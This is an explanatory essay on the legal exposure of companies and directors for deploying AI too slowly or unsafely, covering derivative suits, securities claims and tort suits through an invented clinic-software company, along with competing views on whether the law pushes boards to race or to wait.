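# Legal Exposure for Deploying AI Too Slowly and for Deploying It Unsafely

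## How a company or its directors can be sued over an AI decision

A company that builds or uses artificial intelligence can be sued for moving too slowly or for deploying it unsafely. Under-adoption means building, releasing or using AI more slowly than would best serve the company's value. Unsafe deployment means releasing or using an AI system without the testing or safeguards that would have prevented foreseeable harm. People disagree about whether the fear of lawsuits slows companies down or pushes them to race, which means cutting safety work to release before competitors even though each firm would prefer that all took more care.

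Most of the relevant law is American. The state where a company is incorporated sets the duties its directors owe it. Delaware is especially important because roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank who wrote about boards and AI in 2026. Federal law governs what a company tells its investors, and each state's ordinary law covers most injuries.

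Larkfield is an invented Delaware corporation, listed on a stock exchange, with nine directors. It sells scheduling software to medical clinics and has built an AI assistant that reads patients' messages and tells them how soon to see a doctor. The assistant did well in tests on adults' messages, but the safety team wants six more months to test it on messages about small children. The sales team reports that a rival will launch in eight weeks. The board must decide whether to wait for the extra tests.

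Suppose Larkfield releases its assistant now, and the assistant tells the parents of a feverish baby to wait until Monday. The baby suffers lasting injury, and the family sues Larkfield and probably the clinic. Newspapers find other cases, clinics cancel their contracts, and the share price falls by a third. Investors who bought shares after the chief executive called the assistant "thoroughly tested" sue over that phrase. A shareholder also sues the directors on Larkfield's behalf to recover the company's losses from them.

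Now suppose Larkfield waits, the rival signs up most of the clinics, and the share price falls by the same third. A shareholder can again sue the directors on the company's behalf, for the profit they let go. Investors can sue if they bought on a misleading statement, such as an assurance that the launch was "on schedule" after the board had voted to postpone it. No patient has used the assistant, so it has injured nobody. But if a nurse overlooked a patient's meningitis and the assistant would have sent the patient to hospital, the patient might sue the clinic for working without such a tool.

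All of these people can file a complaint. How far the complaint gets depends on the kind of suit.

### Suing the directors on the company's behalf

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), described this as two suits in one, with the shareholder suing to make the company sue and the company suing the people who are liable to it. Whatever the directors pay therefore goes to the company, and the shareholder benefits only through the value of her shares.

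She has to prove that the directors breached a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to use their power for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. Delaware recognises two such duties. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court said the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before a decision and to act prudently. Liability requires gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's public guide to its corporate law, judges generally look at how much time the directors had, what they read and how critically, and whether they sought expert advice. In Larkfield's case, a judge would look at whether anyone on the board read the safety team's memo and asked what six months would cost.

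The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and to put the company's interests before their own. A Larkfield director who has a large private stake in the rival and votes to wait has a conflict of interest. Owning Larkfield shares does not by itself create a conflict for a director who votes to release, because every shareholder stands to gain in the same way. The duty also forbids directors from making the company break the law for profit and requires them to try in good faith to monitor its compliance with the law. An oversight claim, or Caremark claim, is based on this monitoring requirement. It alleges that directors in bad faith failed to set up a system for monitoring central risks or ignored its warnings.

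A shareholder who sues over a breach of either duty must overcome the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors who were informed, unconflicted and in good faith decided properly. Courts do not review the merits of the decision unless the shareholder produces facts that rebut this presumption, and a bad outcome does not rebut it. *Aronson* extends the protection to a conscious decision not to act. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) reports that Germany also has an explicit version of the rule, while procedural and evidentiary hurdles have a similar effect in the United Kingdom and France.

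Under the rule, directors can be challenged mainly on how they prepared for a decision. Helleringer and Möslein cite *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1985 that directors had breached their duties by preparing too little, whatever the merits of the decision itself. Directors do not need to master the technology. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* provision fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Larkfield's directors could rely on the safety team's report if they followed it. If they overruled it, they would want some other informed basis for their decision on record.

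*Van Gorkom* alarmed boards, and Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the *General Corporation Law*. It lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. It also applies only to damages, so a court can still order directors to do something or to stop. Vick, in *Cooking Caremark?*, calls such clauses "ubiquitous". If Larkfield has one and its directors approved the assistant without opening the memo, they were grossly negligent but owe no damages.

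Since August 2022 a charter can also exculpate officers, the executives who run the company from day to day, but not in a suit by the company or on its behalf. Larkfield's chief executive could therefore owe damages for gross negligence in a derivative suit while the directors who approved her plan could not.

### The demand requirement

Most derivative suits end before a court decides whether anyone breached a duty. Delaware law gives the board, not the shareholders, control over the company's affairs, including its legal claims. A shareholder must therefore first ask the board to bring the suit itself, which lawyers call making a demand. If the board refuses, the business judgment rule protects that decision like any other. The board may even turn down a claim that is likely to succeed if it decides the claim is not worth the time and money.

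Shareholders who want to keep control of the case therefore skip the demand and plead that it would have been futile. In the 2021 *Zuckerberg* decision the Delaware Supreme Court laid down the current test. A judge asks of each director, one by one:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
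3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

Demand is futile if the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the board. The shareholder needs specific facts to show this before she has had a chance to question anyone under oath.

The case shows how the test works. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a new share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial, after spending more than $20 million on its defence. It then paid the other side's lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover that money for Facebook from the people responsible. Facebook's board had nine members by then. The fund accepted that two could judge the matter impartially, and Facebook did not argue that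 Zuckerberg and two others could, so the fund had to show that at least two of the remaining four could not. None of the four had gained personally from the plan, and Facebook's exculpation clause protected them from liability for carelessness alone, so the fund had to rely on their ties to Zuckerberg. It pointed out, among other things, that Reed Hastings's company Netflix bought advertisements from Facebook and that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's friend and mentor. The court found that such ties did not make Hastings, Thiel or a third director beholden to Zuckerberg, and the suit ended without any court considering whether the directors had negotiated the plan well.

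The exculpation clause would have spared the directors from paying damages at the end of the case, and it also removed the likelihood of liability that might have let the shareholder's suit proceed in the first place. Larkfield also has nine directors, so a shareholder angry about either choice would have to allege specific facts showing bad faith, personal gain or dependence for five of them. Alleging only that the directors were hasty or timid would fail.

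A shareholder who clears this hurdle can still lose control of the case. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), discussed in *Aronson*, the board may appoint a committee of independent directors to decide whether the case should continue. If the committee wants to end it, the judge examines the committee's independence, good faith and investigation, and then applies the court's own business judgment.

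A shareholder who wants to sue often needs facts from board minutes and internal reports, which she may demand to inspect. Delaware narrowed that right in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the statute on 27 February 2026. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026), welcomed the statute as a limit on "vexatious" demands, but the limit also applies to shareholders with real grievances.

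### Who pays for the directors

Directors who lose a derivative suit owe the damages personally, but they usually have two forms of financial protection. The first is indemnification, a promise by the company to cover its directors' legal costs and losses. Delaware's rules depend on who is suing. When outsiders such as investors sue, the company may pay a director's expenses, judgments and settlements if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company. In a derivative suit, the Delaware Code allows the company to pay only her expenses, because paying the judgment would mean handing back the damages it had just won. If a court has found her liable, the company needs the court's permission to pay even those expenses.

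A company can buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to cover its leaders' defence costs, settlements and judgments when someone sues them over how they ran the company. Delaware law allows this insurance to cover even losses that the company itself could not lawfully reimburse.

Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, all lawyers at Covington & Burling, note in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* that directors' insurance policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime. The exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling or an admission, so a guilty director has a strong reason to settle before either happens. When they wrote, around 2023, the lawyers found no standard exclusion for claims about AI, but they expected that insurers might add one or cap such claims at a lower limit. They also worried about boards relying on AI output that nobody at the company can explain.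 To address this, they proposed adding a few words to the indemnification agreement so that a director who relies on information from officers is treated as acting in good faith even if AI produced part of it.

### Suing over what the company told investors

A securities class action is a suit by investors who say that false or misleading statements distorted the price at which they traded. One or a few of them sue on behalf of everyone who bought during the relevant period. Any money recovered goes to those investors, less their lawyers' fees. The company and its insurers normally pay it, so people who still hold the shares, including some members of the class, bear part of the cost.

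The usual basis is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An investor has to prove six things:

1. The defendant made a material misstatement, or left out a material fact that made its statements misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.
2. The defendant acted with scienter, which is an intent to deceive or severe recklessness.
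3. The misstatement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The misstatement caused the loss, as when the price drops because the truth comes out.

Courts presume the fourth element, reliance, for shares that trade on an efficient market, on the theory that the price reflects the company's public statements. Without this presumption, each investor would have to show that she had read the statement, and most class actions would fail.

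In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a private claim under this part of Rule 10b-5, even when SEC rules require disclosure, but a half-truth can. Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3%, and the company's offering documents did not mention that an international rule was about to cap the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5%. Its shares fell 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage. If Larkfield's chief executive never mentions testing, investors have no claim under this part of the rule. If she calls the assistant "thoroughly tested" and leaves out the children, they have a basis to sue, because the missing fact changes the meaning of her statement. The SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules in either case.

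Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher, but it covers only the registration statement that a company files when it offers securities to the public. According to the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the statement or the omission of a material fact that the law required it to contain. They need not prove scienter or, in most cases, reliance. They can sue the company, everyone who signed, every director, the underwriters who sold the issue, and the accountants or other experts who vouched for parts of the statement.

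A director can avoid liability by proving that he made a reasonable investigation and believed the document. The company has no such defence and can be liable for an innocent mistake. Damages are roughly the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares were later worth. Defendants can subtract any part of the fall that they prove had another cause. So if Larkfield had sold new shares a month before the baby's injury, investors in that offering would have a far easier case than people who bought existing shares the same day.

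Much of what companies say about AI takes the form of plans and forecasts. The U.S. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* created a safe harbour for such statements. Under the current U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private suit for a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue projection or product plan, if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Without the label and warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, and recklessness is not enough. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings or financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. The Act also requires investors to set out, at the start of a case, facts that support a strong inference of scienter.

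The safe harbour covers Larkfield's statement "We plan to launch in spring, though further testing may delay us", but not "thoroughly tested", which describes the past. If an executive says "We are on schedule for spring" knowing that the board has already voted for a delay, the statement mixes present fact with prediction, and a warning that delay "may" occur would probably not count as meaningful.

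### Suing over an injury

The baby's family would seek compensation through a tort suit, which is a claim for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. The injured people receive the damages, which cover medical costs, lost earnings and suffering, and sometimes include an extra sum to punish the defendant. The company pays from its own funds or from liability insurance, which is separate from D&O cover. Directors seldom have to pay, because board membership alone does not make them liable for the company's torts. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

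The family could argue negligence. It would have to show that Larkfield owed the baby a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (the conduct expected of a reasonable person or professional), and that this caused the injury. Judges and juries often look to industry practice to decide what the standard is. Meson expects the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to be used in this way, as the institute's cybersecurity guide has been. When he wrote, he said, courts had not yet built up a body of decisions citing the AI framework by name.

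The family could also sue under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. These claims focus on the product rather than the company's conduct, and for some defects a maker is liable even if it was careful. Courts use more than one test for whether a product is defective, and they have not settled when software counts as a product.

The clinic is also in the case. It didn't build the assistant, but it chose to put it between its patients and its doctors, and it also had to decide whether to start now or wait. Its contract with Larkfield may settle which of the two ultimately bears the cost, and Meson warns that AI vendors usually write such contracts so that the customer does. The family never signed that contract, so it can sue both.

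One injury can lead to all three kinds of suit, one after another. The family's settlement becomes part of the loss that a shareholder asks the directors to make good, and news of it may lower the share price, giving investors a loss to sue over. A delay has no such first event, only a quarter of disappointing sales. For each kind of suit, the table covers both deploying too slowly and deploying unsafely, and gives the question that courts must settle before anyone can tell whether the suit would succeed.

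| Kind of suit | Under-adoption: Larkfield waits too long | Unsafe deployment: Larkfield releases too early |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit against directors | Can a shareholder ever get past the business judgment rule when the board chose to wait? | When does ignoring a safety warning amount to bad faith, which no exculpation clause covers? |
| Securities class action | Which claims about AI progress mislead investors, and can they sue when a company simply falls behind? | Does an accident turn earlier assurances about safety into fraud? |
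| Tort suit | Can a patient recover because a clinic did not use AI? | Is the system a defective product, and do its maker and its user share the bill? |

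## Three views of which way the law pushes

People who have studied the question disagree about whether deploying AI too slowly or deploying it unsafely will cost a board more. On the speed view, corporate law pushes companies to deploy AI quickly because directors answer only to shareholders. On the caution view, the same law makes going slowly safe because courts leave strategy to the board, while a board that ignores AI's risks could face an oversight claim and a company that injures people could face tort suits. On the market view, lawsuits matter little, and investors' money, skilled staff and rivals determine how fast companies deploy AI.

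### The speed view: directors answer only to shareholders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a short version of the speed view in 2023, when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for the risks it bears. Anthropic reasoned that the larger those risks are, the worse ordinary corporate governance will serve the public, and it thought AI's effects on outsiders might be unprecedentedly large.

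Anthropic's argument is about who can reward and punish directors, rather than whether the law allows them to look beyond shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit and the interests of those it affects. It thought this status was not enough, because the public still cannot hold the directors accountable if they balance these badly. It wrote that public benefit and commercial success go together in most daily decisions, and it wanted the trust for extreme cases, such as a choice between checking a model for catastrophic risks and getting it to market first.

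A company can neglect the public even if most of its shareholders care about it. Hart and Zingales (2017) call this "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, and in their economic model a takeover bid is enough to cause it.

Their numerical example fits Larkfield if its dollars are changed to millions. Suppose the company will be worth $100 million if it waits for the extra tests and $150 million if it launches now, but launching now will do patients $60 million of harm for which Larkfield never pays. Society does better if Larkfield waits, because launching now is worth only $90 million after subtracting the harm. A shareholder would vote to wait if she gave each dollar of the patients' losses more than five-sixths the weight of a dollar of her own.

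A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values Larkfield at $120 million. He announces that once he has a majority, he will launch immediately and force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at $110 million. Each shareholder owns too few shares to decide the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for it. If the bid is going to succeed, she gets more by selling now. If it is going to fail, she can still sell to the bidder at the higher price and buy her shares back at the old one. So every shareholder sells, including those who would have voted to wait, and the bidder makes $30 million. Nobody could profit by doing the reverse, because someone who paid $150 million for a hasty Larkfield to make it careful would own a company worth $100 million. A board that sees such a bid coming has a reason to launch early itself.

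Hart and Zingales think that American law has since closed most of this route. Delaware decisions make it hard to force out the holdouts at a much lower price. Poison pills, which make a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, in effect oblige a bidder to win a vote first, and shareholders do feel responsible when they vote. Hart and Zingales argue that drift can continue to the extent that boards and asset managers believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value, a belief the two consider mistaken. Their example is Martin Shkreli, the former chief executive of the drug company Turing, who raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold and would not lower it again, citing a Delaware law that he said obliged him to maximise returns. Hart and Zingales reply that he could have refused to raise the price without fearing a shareholder suit, by pointing to the damage the increase would do to the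 company's reputation. On this account, corporate law pushes boards towards profit partly because boards misread it, which is a weaker claim than that a slow board will lose in court.

Some people do make the stronger claim. In Governance Intelligence's *How activist investors could turn AI use into a governance test* (2026), Nithya Das, chief legal officer of Diligent, says that failing to use AI could "absolutely" amount to a breach of fiduciary duty. She imagines a board in 2027 that has not used AI, has missed its targets and has lost shareholders money, and then faces a lawsuit that cites all of this. She suggests that just as people expect pay committees to compare salaries with those at similar companies, a director who oversees cybersecurity without comparable data that AI tools could supply may not be taking proper care. But she is mostly talking about directors' use of AI in their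 own work, a narrower matter than how fast the company deploys it. She cites no decided case, and Diligent sells software to boards.

The speed view therefore depends on two factual claims. One is that the company doesn't pay for the harm it causes outsiders, such as the patients' $60 million in the example. The other is that shareholders' powers, or boards' beliefs about those powers, change what boards decide.

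### The caution view: neglect is riskier than slowness

*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), guidance for directors from the law firm Fenwick, states the caution view. Courts rarely second-guess strategy unless directors were grossly negligent. Failing to adopt AI might be a missed opportunity, but the business judgment rule will generally protect the board's decision. Ignoring AI's risks when the company plainly relies on the technology, however, could amount to an oversight failure. The risks listed are legal compliance, privacy and cybersecurity, intellectual property, and effects on the workforce.

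The difference arises because the exculpation clause excuses carelessness but not bad faith. A Larkfield director who votes to wait and turns out to be wrong about the rival is careless at worst. A director who believes the safety team's memo and does nothing about it may be acting in bad faith, and so risks a claim that the charter cannot excuse.

Bafus and colleagues think courts may extend oversight claims to AI, especially where it is central to the business. They draw an analogy to *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), in which Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that the harms from poor cybersecurity increasingly require directors to make sure oversight systems exist. They are lawyers whose firm advises boards on such matters, and they hedge their forecast with "could" and "may".

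They also concede to the speed view that, as AI becomes more important to a company's ability to compete, a board's total inattention to it could count as a failure to inform itself. The protection for going slowly therefore covers boards that have considered AI and chosen to wait. Larkfield's board could qualify for it in one meeting by reading the sales and safety teams' views and recording its reasons for waiting.

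An informed decision to launch early gets the same protection, however, so directors' duties alone favor caution only slightly. The rest of the argument for the caution view has to come from tort law. The parents of the feverish baby can sue without owning shares or proving bad faith. Anthropic pointed out that the public cannot charge a company in advance for the risks it creates, but a tort suit lets some members of the public seek compensation afterwards. Patients whom an earlier launch would have helped are in a much weaker position, since most of them will never know that the delay affected them.

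The caution view's factual claims are that courts will treat neglect of AI's risks as bad faith, and that injured people can prove their cases and collect damages. If only the second claim is true, companies have a reason to be careful, but directors have little personal reason to be, beyond the value of their own shares.

### The market view: money, staff and rivals set the pace

The fear behind the speed view is that profit-minded shareholders will sue directors who put safety first. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026) gives four reasons to think this fear is overstated.

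Directors may protect the public as a means to long-term shareholder value, and a rational director can easily believe that unsafe AI is bad for business. Bad publicity, lawsuits and new compliance costs can cripple a young company short of cash. Even if shareholders suspect that the directors value safety for its own sake, the business judgment rule protects the directors unless the shareholders can show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. Some scholars conclude that a duty to maximise shareholder wealth is unenforceable unless the directors openly admit that they are ignoring it.

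A start-up can also ask new investors to promise not to sue over directors' judgments about safety. Delaware courts have accepted such promises in some settings if they are narrow and reasonable, but never for intentional breaches, so they would not help a director who deliberately sacrificed shareholders' wealth. Weiss's remaining reason is custom. Venture capitalists almost never sue founders, and hesitate to criticise them even in board meetings, because they need a reputation for treating founders well to win their next deal. Governance disputes at start-ups sometimes reach court, as OpenAI's has, but they usually concern a financing round or a sale of the company and seldom an everyday product decision.

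The promises and the custom protect only private start-ups. Larkfield is publicly traded, so most of its shareholders have signed no such promise and have no reputation among founders to protect. The other two reasons apply to Larkfield, with an exception that Weiss draws from *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). Once a board is about to sell the company for cash, shareholders won't share in any long-term gains from safety, and directors generally may no longer weigh other people's interests.

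If the pressure does not come from lawsuits, it must come from somewhere else. Weiss points to informal control over a start-up's essential resources, such as capital, computing power and know-how. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, borrows the term "amoral drift" from Hart and Zingales but blames different people. It blames "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also hold a large stake in the company's future profits.

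Ordinary employees and suppliers tend to want a company to be stable, so that it keeps paying their wages and invoices. But an AI start-up rarely has enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and vast amounts of computing, so it pays partly in shares. People who hold those shares gain if a risky strategy succeeds. If it fails, AI researchers lose less than most workers would, because another company will hire them quickly. Essential staff and suppliers also have more leverage than shareholders, because they can stop the company's work by leaving, while shareholders can sell or vote. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against shareholders and left themselves open to these staff and suppliers.

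*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a chapter by Fried and Reiter (2026), uses OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 as its main example. The directors had very broad legal freedom. A nonprofit controlled the business, its directors apparently had no obligation except to its mission, and a written notice had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which held 49% of the operating business, learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand. Microsoft and Thrive Capital, another investor, pressed for his return.

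Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties and told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the board chose a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a research team there. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman, also signed. On 22 November the board gave in, and three of the four directors who had removed Altman agreed to leave.

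No court was involved, but the employees had money at stake. According to the Harvard chapter, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares during the crisis and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. In February 2024 Thrive bought shares from employees at an $80 billion valuation, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter also cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

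The crisis is strong evidence that a board with no legal duty to its investors can still be unable to defy them. It is weaker evidence about speed and safety. Fried and Reiter think worry about Altman's haste was apparently part of the board's motive, but they allow that personal dislike may explain the firing instead, and they admit they can only speculate about what happened. Employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at a dismissal that nobody had properly explained to them. Few companies depend so heavily on people they cannot replace. Larkfield, for example, would hire a new sales team if its current one walked out over a six-month delay.

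Fried and Reiter also conclude that directors who answer to no investor may do too much as well as too little. OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors, and Altman stayed while several of the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that one careful company does the public much good, because rivals will rush to take whatever business it gives up. Hart and Zingales saw the same problem in a market with two sellers. If Larkfield waits and its rival launches, patients may suffer the harm anyway and Larkfield loses the market. Each company therefore has a reason to race, whatever its directors' legal duties.

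Competition does not always work this way. In another of Hart and Zingales's cases, fierce competition has nearly eliminated the profit on the careless product, so shareholders give up little by refusing to sell it. That result does not account for managers and workers who want the company to survive and who, in the superstakeholder argument, hold the power.

### Penalties that need no lawsuit

Listed companies face similar pressure from activist investors. An activist buys a minority stake and demands changes, often publicly. If the board resists, the activist asks the other shareholders to replace the directors. The business judgment rule does not protect directors from this, because shareholders can vote them out without alleging wrongdoing.

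The clearest documented AI case is the travel company Tripadvisor, although AI was only one of several complaints from the hedge fund Starboard Value. In February 2026, Starboard announced that it intended to nominate candidates for a majority of the board, and it urged Tripadvisor to explore a sale. According to PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, Starboard had acquired more than 9% of the company in July 2025, and it complained in its letter that the pace of change was still unacceptable despite its feedback on strategy and AI.

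*Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (Dixon, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two more campaigns. In March 2026 Irenic Capital wrote to Snap, the social media company, that "AI can and should replace many existing roles". A month later Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. The timing suggests that the letter contributed to the cuts, but does not prove it. Elliott Management made a milder request of the London Stock Exchange Group. It thought investors were exaggerating the threat from AI and wanted the company to explain its AI plans better.

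So far activists have mostly pushed companies to do more with AI. Miles, Rosewater and Williams (2026) of Morgan Stanley write in *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy* that activists who raise AI usually want a company to use it to cut more costs or grow faster. They have seen few broad campaigns against companies for spending too much on AI, though they expect more if companies cannot show returns. Barclays' *US campaigns drive Q1 shareholder activism* reports that activists won 45 board seats in the first quarter of 2026, across all issues, and predicts that slow AI adoption will become a major theme. Few AI campaigns have been named so far, and banks and communications advisers have an interest in making the threat sound large because they sell services to companies that fear activists.

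A board may also replace its chief executive before anyone demands it. Fortune (2025) reports that the chief executives of Boeing, Nike, Stellantis and Hertz left before any active campaign had begun. A new chief executive does not always satisfy an activist investor. *Shareholder Activism* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Elliott still campaigned for sweeping changes to Norwegian Cruise Line's board after the company appointed a new chief executive, and that the two reached an agreement in little over a month. AI was not the deciding issue in any of these cases.

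Evidence that boards dismiss chief executives for lagging in AI is thinner. Fortune (2026) reports that the average tenure of chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of large and smaller American companies, fell from 9.2 years in 2024 to 8.5 in 2025, but the figure does not separate AI from other reasons chief executives leave. James Quincey linked his departure from Coca-Cola to a coming shift driven by AI, but Fortune describes leaving as his own decision. The business software company Workday is a closer example. Channel Dive reports that it changed chief executives while investors worried that AI agents would reduce sales of software like its own. A Bloomberg analyst thought the new leader could put AI into Workday's products faster, but an outsider's expectation does not establish why the board acted.

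Share prices can fall without any campaign or dismissal. The Harvard chapter reports that Samsung lost more than $120 billion in value because investors feared it was losing the AI race.

The speed view and the market view differ partly in what they label as law. Shareholders' power to elect and remove directors comes from corporate law, and Anthropic listed it first among the things that push directors towards profit. Someone who thinks of law as what happens in court will count a shareholder vote at Tripadvisor as market pressure. Either way, shareholders can vote out directors who could not lose a derivative suit.

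### Where the views part

The remaining disagreement is largely about facts, including whether a board that adopts AI too slowly is ever liable. Das expects that it will be, Bafus and colleagues would reserve liability for a board that never thought about AI, and Weiss's reasoning suggests that suits will almost always fail. If Weiss is right, the speed view has to rest on votes, directors' pay and the false belief that Hart and Zingales describe.

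The caution view depends most on liability for unsafe deployment. If courts dismiss oversight claims about AI as readily as they dismiss complaints about bad strategy, directors face little personal risk from either mistake, and the market view becomes more plausible.

Investor suits don't fit neatly into any of the three views, because they punish false statements, which both slow and hasty companies make. Companies that lag have the most reason to exaggerate, and activist investors add to the danger. Dixon and colleagues and Miles and colleagues advise companies to tell investors a convincing story about AI before an activist tells a less favorable one, while Bafus and colleagues warn against AI-washing, or overstating what a company's AI is, does or earns.

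Whether Hart and Zingales's example applies to AI depends on how much of the harm tort law makes companies pay for. If Larkfield had to pay for all $60 million of harm, launching now would leave it worth $90 million, less than if it waited, and the bidder would have nothing to gain. But waiting would be more profitable only if the company expected to pay more than $50 million, or five-sixths of the harm. That share falls when patients never sue or cannot prove what caused their injury, and when the company is too poor to pay what it owes. For a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company responsible, the share could be very small.

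The views also differ on whether a company can opt out. Anthropic's trust is based on the assumption that directors will decide differently if they answer to different people. OpenAI's current charter goes further by forbidding directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. On the market view, such arrangements will give way because they don't bind funders, staff or rivals. OpenAI's restructuring offers evidence for both sides. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI ending its cap on investors' profits, and OpenAI removed the cap. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge.

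## Can directors be held liable for adopting AI too slowly?

Directors who considered AI and decided to wait almost certainly cannot be held liable. As of December 2026, no one is known to have sued directors for adopting AI too slowly, although Das and others have predicted such a suit.

Shareholders have sued boards over AI, but mainly over how the company built it. *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, describes a suit alleging that Microsoft's directors knowingly let the company infringe copyright while developing its AI products. *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026), from the same blog, reports that an Adobe shareholder sued chief executive Shantanu Narayen and 13 other current and former officers and directors in April 2026. That suit also grew out of an intellectual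 property dispute. It comes a little closer to a complaint about slowness because the shareholder linked Narayen's departure to "Adobe's failed AI strategy", but he treated the departure as a result of the alleged misconduct. Shareholders' lawyers have good reason to build a case on lawbreaking, because an exculpation clause protects directors from liability for poor strategy but not for knowing violations of law.

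### The Cubs and the floodlights

The closest precedent for refusing a technology is *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), in which an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by a minority shareholder in the Chicago Cubs who wanted damages and an order to install floodlights. The Cubs were the only one of the twenty major league teams that had not scheduled night games. They lost money on baseball every year from 1961 to 1965. Their weekend crowds were similar to those of the Chicago White Sox, but the White Sox drew far more people on weekdays, when they generally played at night.

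Philip Wrigley, the Cubs' president, owned about 80% of the shares. According to the shareholder, Wrigley refused to install lights because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighborhood, and he had admitted that he did not care whether the club would gain financially. The other directors went along with him.

The court itself supplied a business reason for a director to worry about the neighborhood, since a run-down one might keep spectators away and lower the value of the ballpark. The judges did not say that Wrigley was right, because they thought that was beyond their ability to decide. They found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest in his motives, and held that directors need not copy competitors, even when their own company is losing money.

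The shareholder had also failed to show a loss. He did not allege that night games had made the other clubs more profitable, or that the Cubs would come out ahead after paying all the extra costs. Similarly, a shareholder suing over AI would have to show that it raised the profits of rivals that bought it and would have raised her own company's, after the cost of the software, the staff and any mistakes. Better data might let her do this, but she would still face the business judgment rule.

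An Illinois decision does not bind Delaware's courts, although the Cubs were a Delaware corporation and the judges relied partly on Delaware law. Unlike most directors of listed companies, Wrigley also bore about four-fifths of any loss he caused.

### A suit against a slow board

Suppose Larkfield's board votes to wait six months, the rival signs up most of the clinics, and a shareholder sues the nine directors for the lost profit. To sue without first making a demand on the board, she has to show that at least five of them could not consider it impartially. They did not profit personally from waiting, and they do not depend on anyone who did. Her remaining argument is that they face a substantial likelihood of liability, so the judge has to consider the strength of her claim at the start of the case.

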